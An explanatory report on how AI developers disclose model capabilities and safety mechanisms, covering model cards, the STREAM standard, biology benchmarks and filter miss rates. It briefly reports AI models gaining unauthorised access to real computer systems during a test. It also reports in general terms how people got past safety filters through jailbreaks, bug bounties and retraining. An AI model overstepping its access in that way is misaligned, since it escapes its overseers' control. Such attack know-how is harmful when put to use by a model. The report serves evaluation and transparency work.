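# Disclosing AI Safety Mechanisms and How They Match Model Capabilities

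## What are safety disclosures, and where did they come from?

AI safety disclosures are documents in which developers of advanced AI describe what their models can do, what harm could follow and what the developers have done to prevent it. The best-known kind is the model report, usually called a "model card" or "system card", which a company publishes when it releases a new model. Customers, insurers and governments depend on these documents because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders can see little of how a company builds, tests and protects its systems.

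Suppose an official at a hospital network is choosing between models from two developers in September 2026, and wants the one that criminals would find harder to use for breaking into computers. The official has Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September. Anthropic writes that its new models have the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released, that it has chosen a wider safety margin for its filters, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its protections). OpenAI writes that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that it has significantly strengthened its protections. The official cannot rank the two from these statements, because Anthropic compares its new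 models with its own earlier ones, while OpenAI rates Astra on its own scale.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. A system is the model together with the software, tools, filters and rules through which people use it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an unusually clear example of the difference, because they are two systems with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has filters that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. How well the model is protected therefore depends on which system people are using.

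Even a careful developer can leave it unclear whether a score belongs to the bare model or to a product. Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in its summary and "no safeguards" in a later passage on test methods, so readers have to work out which description applies.

A capability is what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to bring out its best performance. A safety mechanism, also called a "safeguard" or "mitigation", is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Anthropic's listed safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are real-time filters on conversations, controls on who may bypass those filters, rewards for people who find weaknesses, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is also a safety mechanism, but it makes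 capability harder to measure, because a model that refuses a question about viruses scores no better than one that cannot answer it. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of the model without that training.

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer says that stronger safety mechanisms become necessary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such threshold, the Critical level, which a model reaches if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic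 potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1, while admitting that it cannot be fully confident either way. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safety mechanisms are working. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk as "low, but still not negligible". The hospital official wants to know this residual risk. A very capable model with strong protections may carry less of it than a weaker model with poor ones, so neither a list of capabilities nor a list of protections is enough by itself.

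### From two pages to two hundred

The earliest disclosures used little of this vocabulary because they addressed other concerns. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) pointed out that every electronic component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, while machine learning datasets had no standard documentation. They proposed seven groups of questions, covering topics from why a dataset was created to how it would be maintained, and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also opposed automating the process because they wanted dataset creators to reflect on their work.

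Later that year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their model card was a one- or two-page record with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. They mainly wanted developers to break down test results by group. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and an average score hides a failure of that kind. In the sample card for a smile detector, the breakdown showed that when the software labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. The card had only one prompt about safety mechanisms, which was probably enough for a smile detector. That prompt, under ethical considerations, covered the risk mitigation strategies the developer had used.

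The system card originated in social media, when Meta published a prototype in February 2022 for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why system cards are needed. The same image classifier can be used in a filter for harmful content or in a recommender, and a model card does not show which. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, proposed an overview of a system's components and how they interact. Meta also warned, as later developers have, that too much detail could help attackers.

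OpenAI adopted the term in March 2023 and focused the document on risks. A footnote in the *GPT-4 System Card* credits both earlier formats and includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. More than 50 outside experts probed the model for OpenAI. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet. The card also compares an early version that had minimal safety measures with the version OpenAI launched. This gave readers a first view of what the measures changed, but OpenAI says it cherry-picked the printed examples, so they illustrate the effect without measuring it.

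Disclosures also lost some of their older content at the same time. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing both competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had put basic facts like these near the top of their model card. They accepted that a company might need to keep its training data private, but still asked for a minimum of information about it.

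The GPT-4 card had no danger threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. Safety frameworks supplied such thresholds. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by March 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. A published threshold lets readers at least ask whether a model has crossed it and whether the promised protections are in place. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) had also suggested that developers describe a model's capabilities and risks before and after mitigations, and how well they expected the mitigations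 to work.

Today's model reports contain all these layers. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to the model's welfare. Other reports are short because they refer back to earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the company's safety approach as largely the same as in two earlier cards, so readers have to read three documents to learn what the protections are.

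### Four documents with different jobs

Developers disclose safety information in model reports and in other documents, which differ in what they cover and when they appear.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Policy for all of a developer's models: the capability thresholds and the safety mechanisms each one requires | In advance, with occasional revisions |
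| Model report | The capabilities, risks and safety mechanisms of one release | With the release, sometimes with later amendments |
| Periodic risk report | The risks and safety mechanisms of all the developer's models together | At intervals of some months |
| Incident report | One failure or near miss, its causes and its effects | After the event |

In a safety framework, a developer promises to take certain safety measures. Anthropic, for example, promises to add security and deployment safeguards when its models reach certain capability thresholds. Readers can look in the model report to see whether the developer kept that promise for a particular release. Developers can update a report after publishing it. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card shows that OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests on 22 September and, a week later, an appendix on "dots", always-on agents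 that run on Astra. The appendix was needed because the agents were a new system, even though they ran on an existing model.

Periodic risk reports cover what release-day reports leave out, such as unreleased models and lapses that aren't tied to one launch. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models. One of them is more capable than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest public line, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report also admitted that the filters against biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected about 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

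The UK government suggested that incident reports describe the event, its location and dates, the people it affected and the harm it did, the models involved, who was responsible for the response, and how the developer could have avoided it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and that an error in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The September card repeats the new rating, cites the incidents as the reason, and refers readers elsewhere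 for the argument.

### What "standardised" can mean

A common template for all developers might help with the hospital official's problem, depending on whether it standardises the questions developers answer, the methods they use to measure the answers, or the times at which they report.

Getting developers to answer the same questions is the easiest part to arrange, and model cards partly achieved it. But Mitchell and colleagues let developers tailor the sections, and the questions they chose predate the models that now cause most concern. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results, the original template has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Later proposals are meant to fill that gap.

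Agreement on methods is harder, as the analogy with electronics shows. Gebru and colleagues noted that a component's datasheet complements international standards, which specify how to test such components and draw on the work of close to 20,000 experts. Those tests make two manufacturers' figures for a capacitor comparable. Machine learning adopted the datasheet without having such standards. Mitchell and colleagues wrote at the time that the field had neither standard stress tests nor standard formats for the results, and their proposal mainly supplied a format.

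The September card shows how much a test's method can affect its results. Anthropic had updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. On the old version, Opus 5, another of the company's models, scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, the order reversed, with Mythos 5 scoring 0.59 and Opus 5 scoring 0.55. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for its CB-1 judgement, which is fair because both models scored far above the human expert average of 0.221. But differences this small matter when comparing companies, because a rival's lead of three or four points could come entirely from the way it ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models, starts from the finding that readers cannot reliably compare results across sources.

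The timing of disclosures matters because AI systems keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. If one company reports before release and another some weeks after, their figures may describe different stages of testing even if both report honestly. With common timing, every developer would report at the same points, for instance before each release, at fixed intervals and within a set number of days after an incident. Some laws now impose deadlines of this kind.

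Disclosures can share a list of headings without giving comparable answers. If both September documents asked "Has the model reached a capability threshold?", OpenAI could answer yes, Critical in cybersecurity, and Anthropic could answer yes, CB-1 in biology and chemistry. The official still could not tell which system is harder to misuse. Shared words do not help much either, because companies use them differently. In the policies that METR excerpted in 2025, "critical" is the top grade on OpenAI's scale, part of Google DeepMind's general name for its thresholds, and the level at which Meta will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk. Mitchell and colleagues expected a limit of this sort. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that model cards could be standardised enough to prevent misleading accounts of results, intended or not, and they recommended using outside audits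 and adversarial testing alongside them.

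## How should a developer report what a model can do?

When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it reported a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its older o1 model. The test measures how well models can find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. o3 was probably better at virology than o1, though readers could reasonably have concluded from these scores that it wasn't. OpenAI had used a format with one correct option per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to select every correct option. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti recount in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

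Both models may have reached the highest score that the easier format could register. Guesses are also more likely to be right in that format. With five options and one right answer, a guess succeeds one time in five, but if any combination of options can be right, there are 31 possible answers. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not account for the whole change. But OpenAI named the format without explaining how it might affect the scores. It did explain this for another test, ProtocolQA, when it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

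### What a score leaves open

A score is evidence about a particular danger, so readers need to know the threat model: who might cause harm, by what route, and what help they would need from an AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A small group with no more than undergraduate science training and about $15,000 is trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and its main obstacle is laboratory technique. A troubleshooting test is a good measure of the help this group would need, unlike a quiz on textbook biology, whose answers the group could look up.

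Readers also need something to compare the score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but gave little idea of how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the same chart. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the virology experts took a harder format of the test than Gemini did. Human scores will also be too low if the people were short of time or had no reason to try hard, and the model will then look more dangerous than it is.

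Chance affects scores too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of all the similar ones a tester could have asked. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the tester drew other samples, runs from 74% to 89%. For a second model that scores 87%, the same kind of calculation gives roughly 79% to 92%. The ranges overlap so much that the four-point lead could easily be luck. Asking four times as many questions would roughly halve the width of each range. NIST, the US standards agency, has shown with results from 22 advanced models that a more complex statistical method can often measure this uncertainty more precisely.

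Elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, can change a score more than chance does. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better supporting software. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computing time and the testers keep the best of five attempts. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation will therefore publish a lower figure, even if it is honest, and its model will seem safer than a rival's. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), who collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, warn that developers reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

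### Which safety mechanisms were on

The most important test condition to report is which safety mechanisms were active. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses and answers 30 of the other 40 correctly. Its score is 30%, which looks weak, but it answered 75% of the questions it attempted correctly. Anyone who gets around the refusals can use that stronger model.

For this reason Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to publish results with the mechanisms off and with them on. A test with them off approximates what an attacker could get by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing its weights. A test with them on shows what the model will do for someone using the released system. They distinguish four possible outcomes:

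| | With mechanisms on, it reliably refuses | With mechanisms on, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **With mechanisms off, no dangerous capability found** | Low risk, probably even if the developer publishes the weights | Release may be safe, but the protections need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **With mechanisms off, dangerous capability found** | Release through a controlled service may be acceptable; publishing the weights is not | No release until the protections are stronger |

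A developer needs to test a model with the mechanisms both on and off, because testing only with them on cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom one, and testing only with them off cannot distinguish the left column from the right. Reliable refusal in a test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people keep finding new ways to get past refusals. Attacks on the mechanisms themselves need their own tests, which the next section covers.

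A developer can easily switch off a filter that runs as separate software. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, because the developer may have trained refusal and other skills together and never had a version with only the skills. It then has to make a "helpful-only" version for testing. Bowen and colleagues found that developers had used such versions without describing them well. Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests, and Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without stating how often it refused. The extra training used to make these versions can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safety measures scored higher than the version without them. Testing only the version without safety measures can therefore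 understate what a model can do, which is another reason to publish both results.

Those examples date from early 2025 or before. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how models refuse biological requests, reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that, without safeguards, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 would probably match or exceed its predecessor in capabilities relevant to biological risk. Such a statement is useful only if readers know exactly what "without safeguards" means, which the September card left unclear for Mythos 5.1.

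### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") in August 2025 to turn these needs into a checklist. They based the first draft on an earlier checklist by one of the group and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six categories and applies to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

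| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability the test bears on; the scores that would show the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and the answer format; who wrote the answer key and who checked it; how people or a model graded open answers |
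| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model; the safety mechanisms active; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and what to compare the model with instead |
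| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; expected improvements; time for review; disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. For active safety mechanisms, the developer must at least list those running in each test and state whether the testers tried to get past them. For full credit, the developer must also describe how hard the testers tried, for instance in hours of work, or explain why they did not try. If refusals affected the results, the developer should say how many questions the model refused. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer in which an imaginary red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed 47 jailbreaking techniques over 240 hours.

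McCaslin and colleagues give a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and nothing for the rest. To earn half a point, the report must include everything in the criterion's minimum requirements, and to earn a full point it must also include all or most of the additional details. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies, but they kept the half point because incomplete information can still be useful.

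The details must be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for human scores that a test's designers published in their own paper if its report leaves them out. Under this rule, the GPT-5.2 report could not rely on earlier documents for information that its chemical and biological results depend on. This makes reports longer, though McCaslin and colleagues think a few sentences will be enough for many of the criteria.

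The criteria on interpretation are the most demanding, because they cover the developer's reasoning as well as its test. Under one of them, the developer should state what results would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it recorded this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outsider. In another invented example, a developer gives two government institutes a list of five warning signs before testing starts and agrees that any three will mean a higher risk level. The developer can still change its mind later, but it has to admit that it did. The developer should also report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since some teams have had only days or even hours. If team members disagreed about the risk, the report should describe the disagreement and how the company resolved it.

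Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as which pathogen a question concerns or how testers got past a filter. A developer can omit them without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the developer confirms this in its report and includes that party's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues call this statement an attestation. Its value depends on how much the party saw, and a party that received only assertions about test results can attest to very little. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks access to a company's internal tests from bare assertions about the results up to full reports and red-teaming transcripts. A separate proposal, "audit cards", would record the resources and access that evaluators had.

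### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the grades are probably higher than was typical of the industry in 2025. The developers wrote the reports before STREAM existed, and newer models have long since replaced those three, so the grades are best treated as a record of past reporting.

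For most of the tests, two analysts independently compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. The three researchers then settled disagreements in meetings, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well, but the exercise did not test whether outsiders can apply the standard.

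OpenAI's best result was on ProtocolQA, where its report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria. On its long-form questions about biological risk, the report met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The three reports did better collectively, with 16 of 23 criteria at least partly met by at least one report and eight of those fully met.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but the total here is 23 because some are alternatives. Three concern grading by people and three concern grading by a model, and a test normally needs only one set. Another three apply if the developer gives human scores, and two apply if it does not. A test with one kind of grader and a human comparison therefore has 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria to meet. Fewer apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no graders.

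The companies could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic published the human scores.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues discuss three of them: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most when a test is private. Anthropic described one such test as 33 questions about biological weapons and steps in making them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A company might worry about giving away dangerous information, or about the question ending up in the training data of later models. Hiding the name of the pathogen would deal with much of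 the first concern, and publishing a single question does little harm to a test. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also recommends one sample question for each benchmark, with hazardous details removed if necessary.

Developers have stronger reasons to withhold details about elicitation, because these could help attackers or competitors. STREAM proposes having an outsider check them. On falsification, Anthropic had published a threshold for each test but had not explained how results across several tests would combine into a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, and suggest that it publish an indicative set of warning results that it can revise.

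Newer evidence suggests that elicitation is still poorly reported. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined 41 documents, including 21 from seven organisations that release models or benchmarks and 20 research papers about testing. Only 13% gave the elicitation budget, meaning the effort and computing power used to get the score. The exact figure is uncertain because the two people who classified the documents often disagreed. But the share was below 25% in every group, so one careless group is unlikely to explain the low figure.

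*Evaluation Cards* reports similar results on a much larger scale, mostly for ordinary benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and measurement lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported results, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Neither project graded reports against all of STREAM, so they cannot show whether developers have improved on its other criteria.

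### What a good STREAM grade cannot tell the reader

STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself. A developer could get full marks for accurately describing an irrelevant test that it ran badly and drew the wrong conclusion from, and a low grade for a brief account of an excellent test. McCaslin and colleagues state that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. But a well-documented report gives outside experts enough information to notice that a test was irrelevant.

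They will need that information more as models improve, because benchmarks are becoming less useful for ruling out danger. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a skill, but a high score is weaker evidence that it has one, since answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than working in a laboratory. In 2026 SecureBio reported that advanced models had passed its human-expert baselines in biology, so a developer can rarely rule out danger just by showing that its model scores below experts. STREAM lets a developer leave out the human comparison when earlier models are already far ahead of experts, as long as it provides another comparison. If that comparison is with the previous model, each release can look like a small step even as the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

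Two kinds of test come closer to the real danger. The first is the uplift study, in which people attempt a difficult task with and without AI, and researchers measure how much the AI helped. Researchers cannot safely ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus or recruit terrorists to try, so they substitute a harmless organism and ordinary participants. The most important thing to report is therefore how closely these substitutes resemble the real case. Version 1 of STREAM was not designed for uplift studies, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on them, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task and whether experts helped to design it. Uplift studies and other methods besides benchmarks make up a large part of developers' testing for biological risk. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* put benchmarks at around 40% of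 Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

The other kind of test gives a model tools and a long task to complete as an agent. STREAM has a few provisions for such tests, including describing the tools and what counts as success. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, adds principles for designing them. The tasks should correspond to successive steps toward causing harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model could complete the whole sequence, and the human comparison should be precisely specified. International guidance is less helpful, because the AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from a group of government AI institutes, leaves out both agent tests and tests of safeguards.

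McCaslin and colleagues expected that extending STREAM to cyberattacks or to AI that improves itself would be fairly simple. As of December 2026, there appears to be no second version, no edition for another field, and no published grading of a 2026 model report against all of STREAM's criteria. Others have reused parts of it. Angulo and colleagues, for example, adopted its elicitation section for their own disclosure form. A developer reporting a cyber test can reuse most of the checklist, because the questions about the model version, active safety mechanisms, computing limits and number of runs do not depend on biology. The developer would still have to write its own account of the threat and decide which human hackers make a fair comparison.

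## How should a developer report its safety mechanisms?

Testers try to make a safety mechanism fail, whereas in capability tests they try to get the best out of a model. If a developer writes only that "our filters block dangerous requests", readers learn what the filters are for, but they also need to know how often the filters fail, how hard somebody had to work to beat them, and how many harmless requests they block.

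### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a filter checks 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. It blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and lets 5 through, so its miss rate is 5%. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests, which is a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even with these low rates, only 95 of the 1,094 requests it blocks, about 9%, are dangerous. This percentage is the filter's precision, while its recall is the percentage of dangerous requests it blocks, here 95%.

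The developer could make the filter stricter, so that it misses only 2 dangerous requests but blocks 2,997 harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum, in its report on safety mechanisms for advanced models, calls this trade-off inherent in detection systems. A filter that blocked everything would miss no dangerous requests, so a miss rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

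Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a dangerous request gets through. If someone sends one 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one wording will probably stop a similar one, while a person who finds a working trick may get through almost every time. Adversarial testers therefore look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and a developer should report the hours they spent looking alongside the miss rate.

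A perfect score is weaker evidence when the test is small. If a filter blocks all 25 harmful prompts in a random sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. If it blocks all 300 in a larger random sample, that limit falls to about 1%.

### Safety training and filters

Safety training changes the model itself, so that it refuses harmful requests and behaves as its developer intends when it works alone. The Frontier Model Forum admits that this training can be shallow. People can get past it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, and retraining the model on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo it. Saying only that the model was trained to refuse omits these weaknesses, so a developer should also report how often the model refuses plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and legitimate questions, such as those about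 medicine. If customers can retrain the model, they also need the refusal rate after retraining.

Filters are separate software that checks what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes filters on the written request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image. To judge whether such filters work, readers also need to know how often they miss harmful content when people try to evade them, and how often they flag harmless content in ordinary use.

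Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) includes many such figures. It covers the protections Anthropic requires for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main protection is a set of language models that filter requests and answers in real time.

In one test, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak methods to make about 10,000 examples. The filters blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of them. This is a good result, though 10,000 variations on 25 questions are less varied than 10,000 separate questions. Anthropic also replayed attacks from a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, using only attacks that had drawn detailed answers from a model. The new filters stopped 98.3% of these, and an older version stopped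 93.1%. This comparison is encouraging because the older version had withstood thousands of hours of attack. However, the attackers had developed their methods on an early version and had no chance to adapt to the new one.

Two other results look much worse. The filters blocked only 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons, and 72.3% of those in the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic explains that both tests leave out the questions most relevant to its threat model, and that it never expected to block everything in them. Without that explanation, a reader might wrongly conclude that about a third of dangerous requests get through.

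Anthropic's evidence from human attackers comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four got past them on all eight. They took an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. The challenge tested an earlier version of the filters, and Anthropic warns that the released version may be less robust because it uses smaller models and aims for fewer false alarms.

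Anthropic published the scores, so readers can check part of its argument. The company writes that an unguarded model's answers scored "consistently much higher" than those the challengers extracted, but on one of the eight questions in its table, the challengers averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model 4.4. Anthropic also acknowledges that challengers moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have extracted more if they had continued.

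Readers cannot rerun these tests, because the questions are private, and they cannot tell how many ordinary users the filters obstruct. The false-alarm figures come from an experiment in which Anthropic retrained filters on variations of newly discovered jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The false-alarm figures are useful because people asking expert-level biology questions are among those most likely to encounter such a filter, but they probably overstate the rate for everyone else.

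Human hours are also becoming a less complete measure of testing effort. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters. A developer that attacks its own filters with software should report the number of attempts or the computing power used, since "50 hours" could describe one person or thousands of agents.

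### When one miss rate is not enough

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, and published a model card for it. The card describes the classifier's design, intended use, training and test data, and trade-off between precision and recall, and reports results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as Black, about two and a half times the 15.5% miss rate for the next-worst group.

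An average over all the images would have hidden this gap, as averages did with the face recognition software that led to the first model cards. Margaret Mitchell, who led that earlier work, also co-wrote the analysis. A child-protection organisation can use the card to decide where to set the detection threshold and when a person should look at an image.

People outside OpenAI can't easily repeat the test, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases. Readers have to trust that those cases resemble the images people upload today. They also can't tell whether a competing classifier would do better, since its maker has probably published nothing comparable. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing a result it could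 be criticized for, and want it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the racial breakdown also needs improvement.

### Accounts and access

Account monitoring looks for abuse that filters missed. It can use slower and more powerful software than a real-time filter, because no user is waiting, and it can connect evidence from several accounts. The developer can then suspend a user or contact the authorities. For example, OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, uses a classifier to look for new ones, and reports what it finds.

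The number of accounts a developer has closed is hard to interpret, because it rises both when abuse increases and when detection improves. More useful measures are the share of known abusers that the monitoring finds, the time between the first abuse and the response, and the share of suspensions that were mistakes. Developers rarely know how many abusers they have, but they can test their monitoring on a group whose size they know. Anthropic, for example, planned to run its monitoring on the systems that bug-bounty participants attack and see how well it identified the people who got past the filters.

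Access limits determine who may use a system, or a version of it with weaker protections. Anthropic's May 2025 report describes manual checks on customers who want an exemption from its filters. Staff look at whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. A phrase such as "trusted access" leaves out who qualifies, which protections the developer removes and whether monitoring continues. To show that the limits work, a developer could report how often testers with false identities or stolen credentials got in, and how quickly it cancelled leaked credentials. A criminal who steals a trusted customer's login doesn't need a jailbreak, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials.

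### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Weight security aims to prevent such theft through measures such as restricting who can access the weights and how data leaves the company's network. Eleven of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in 2025 covered weight security.

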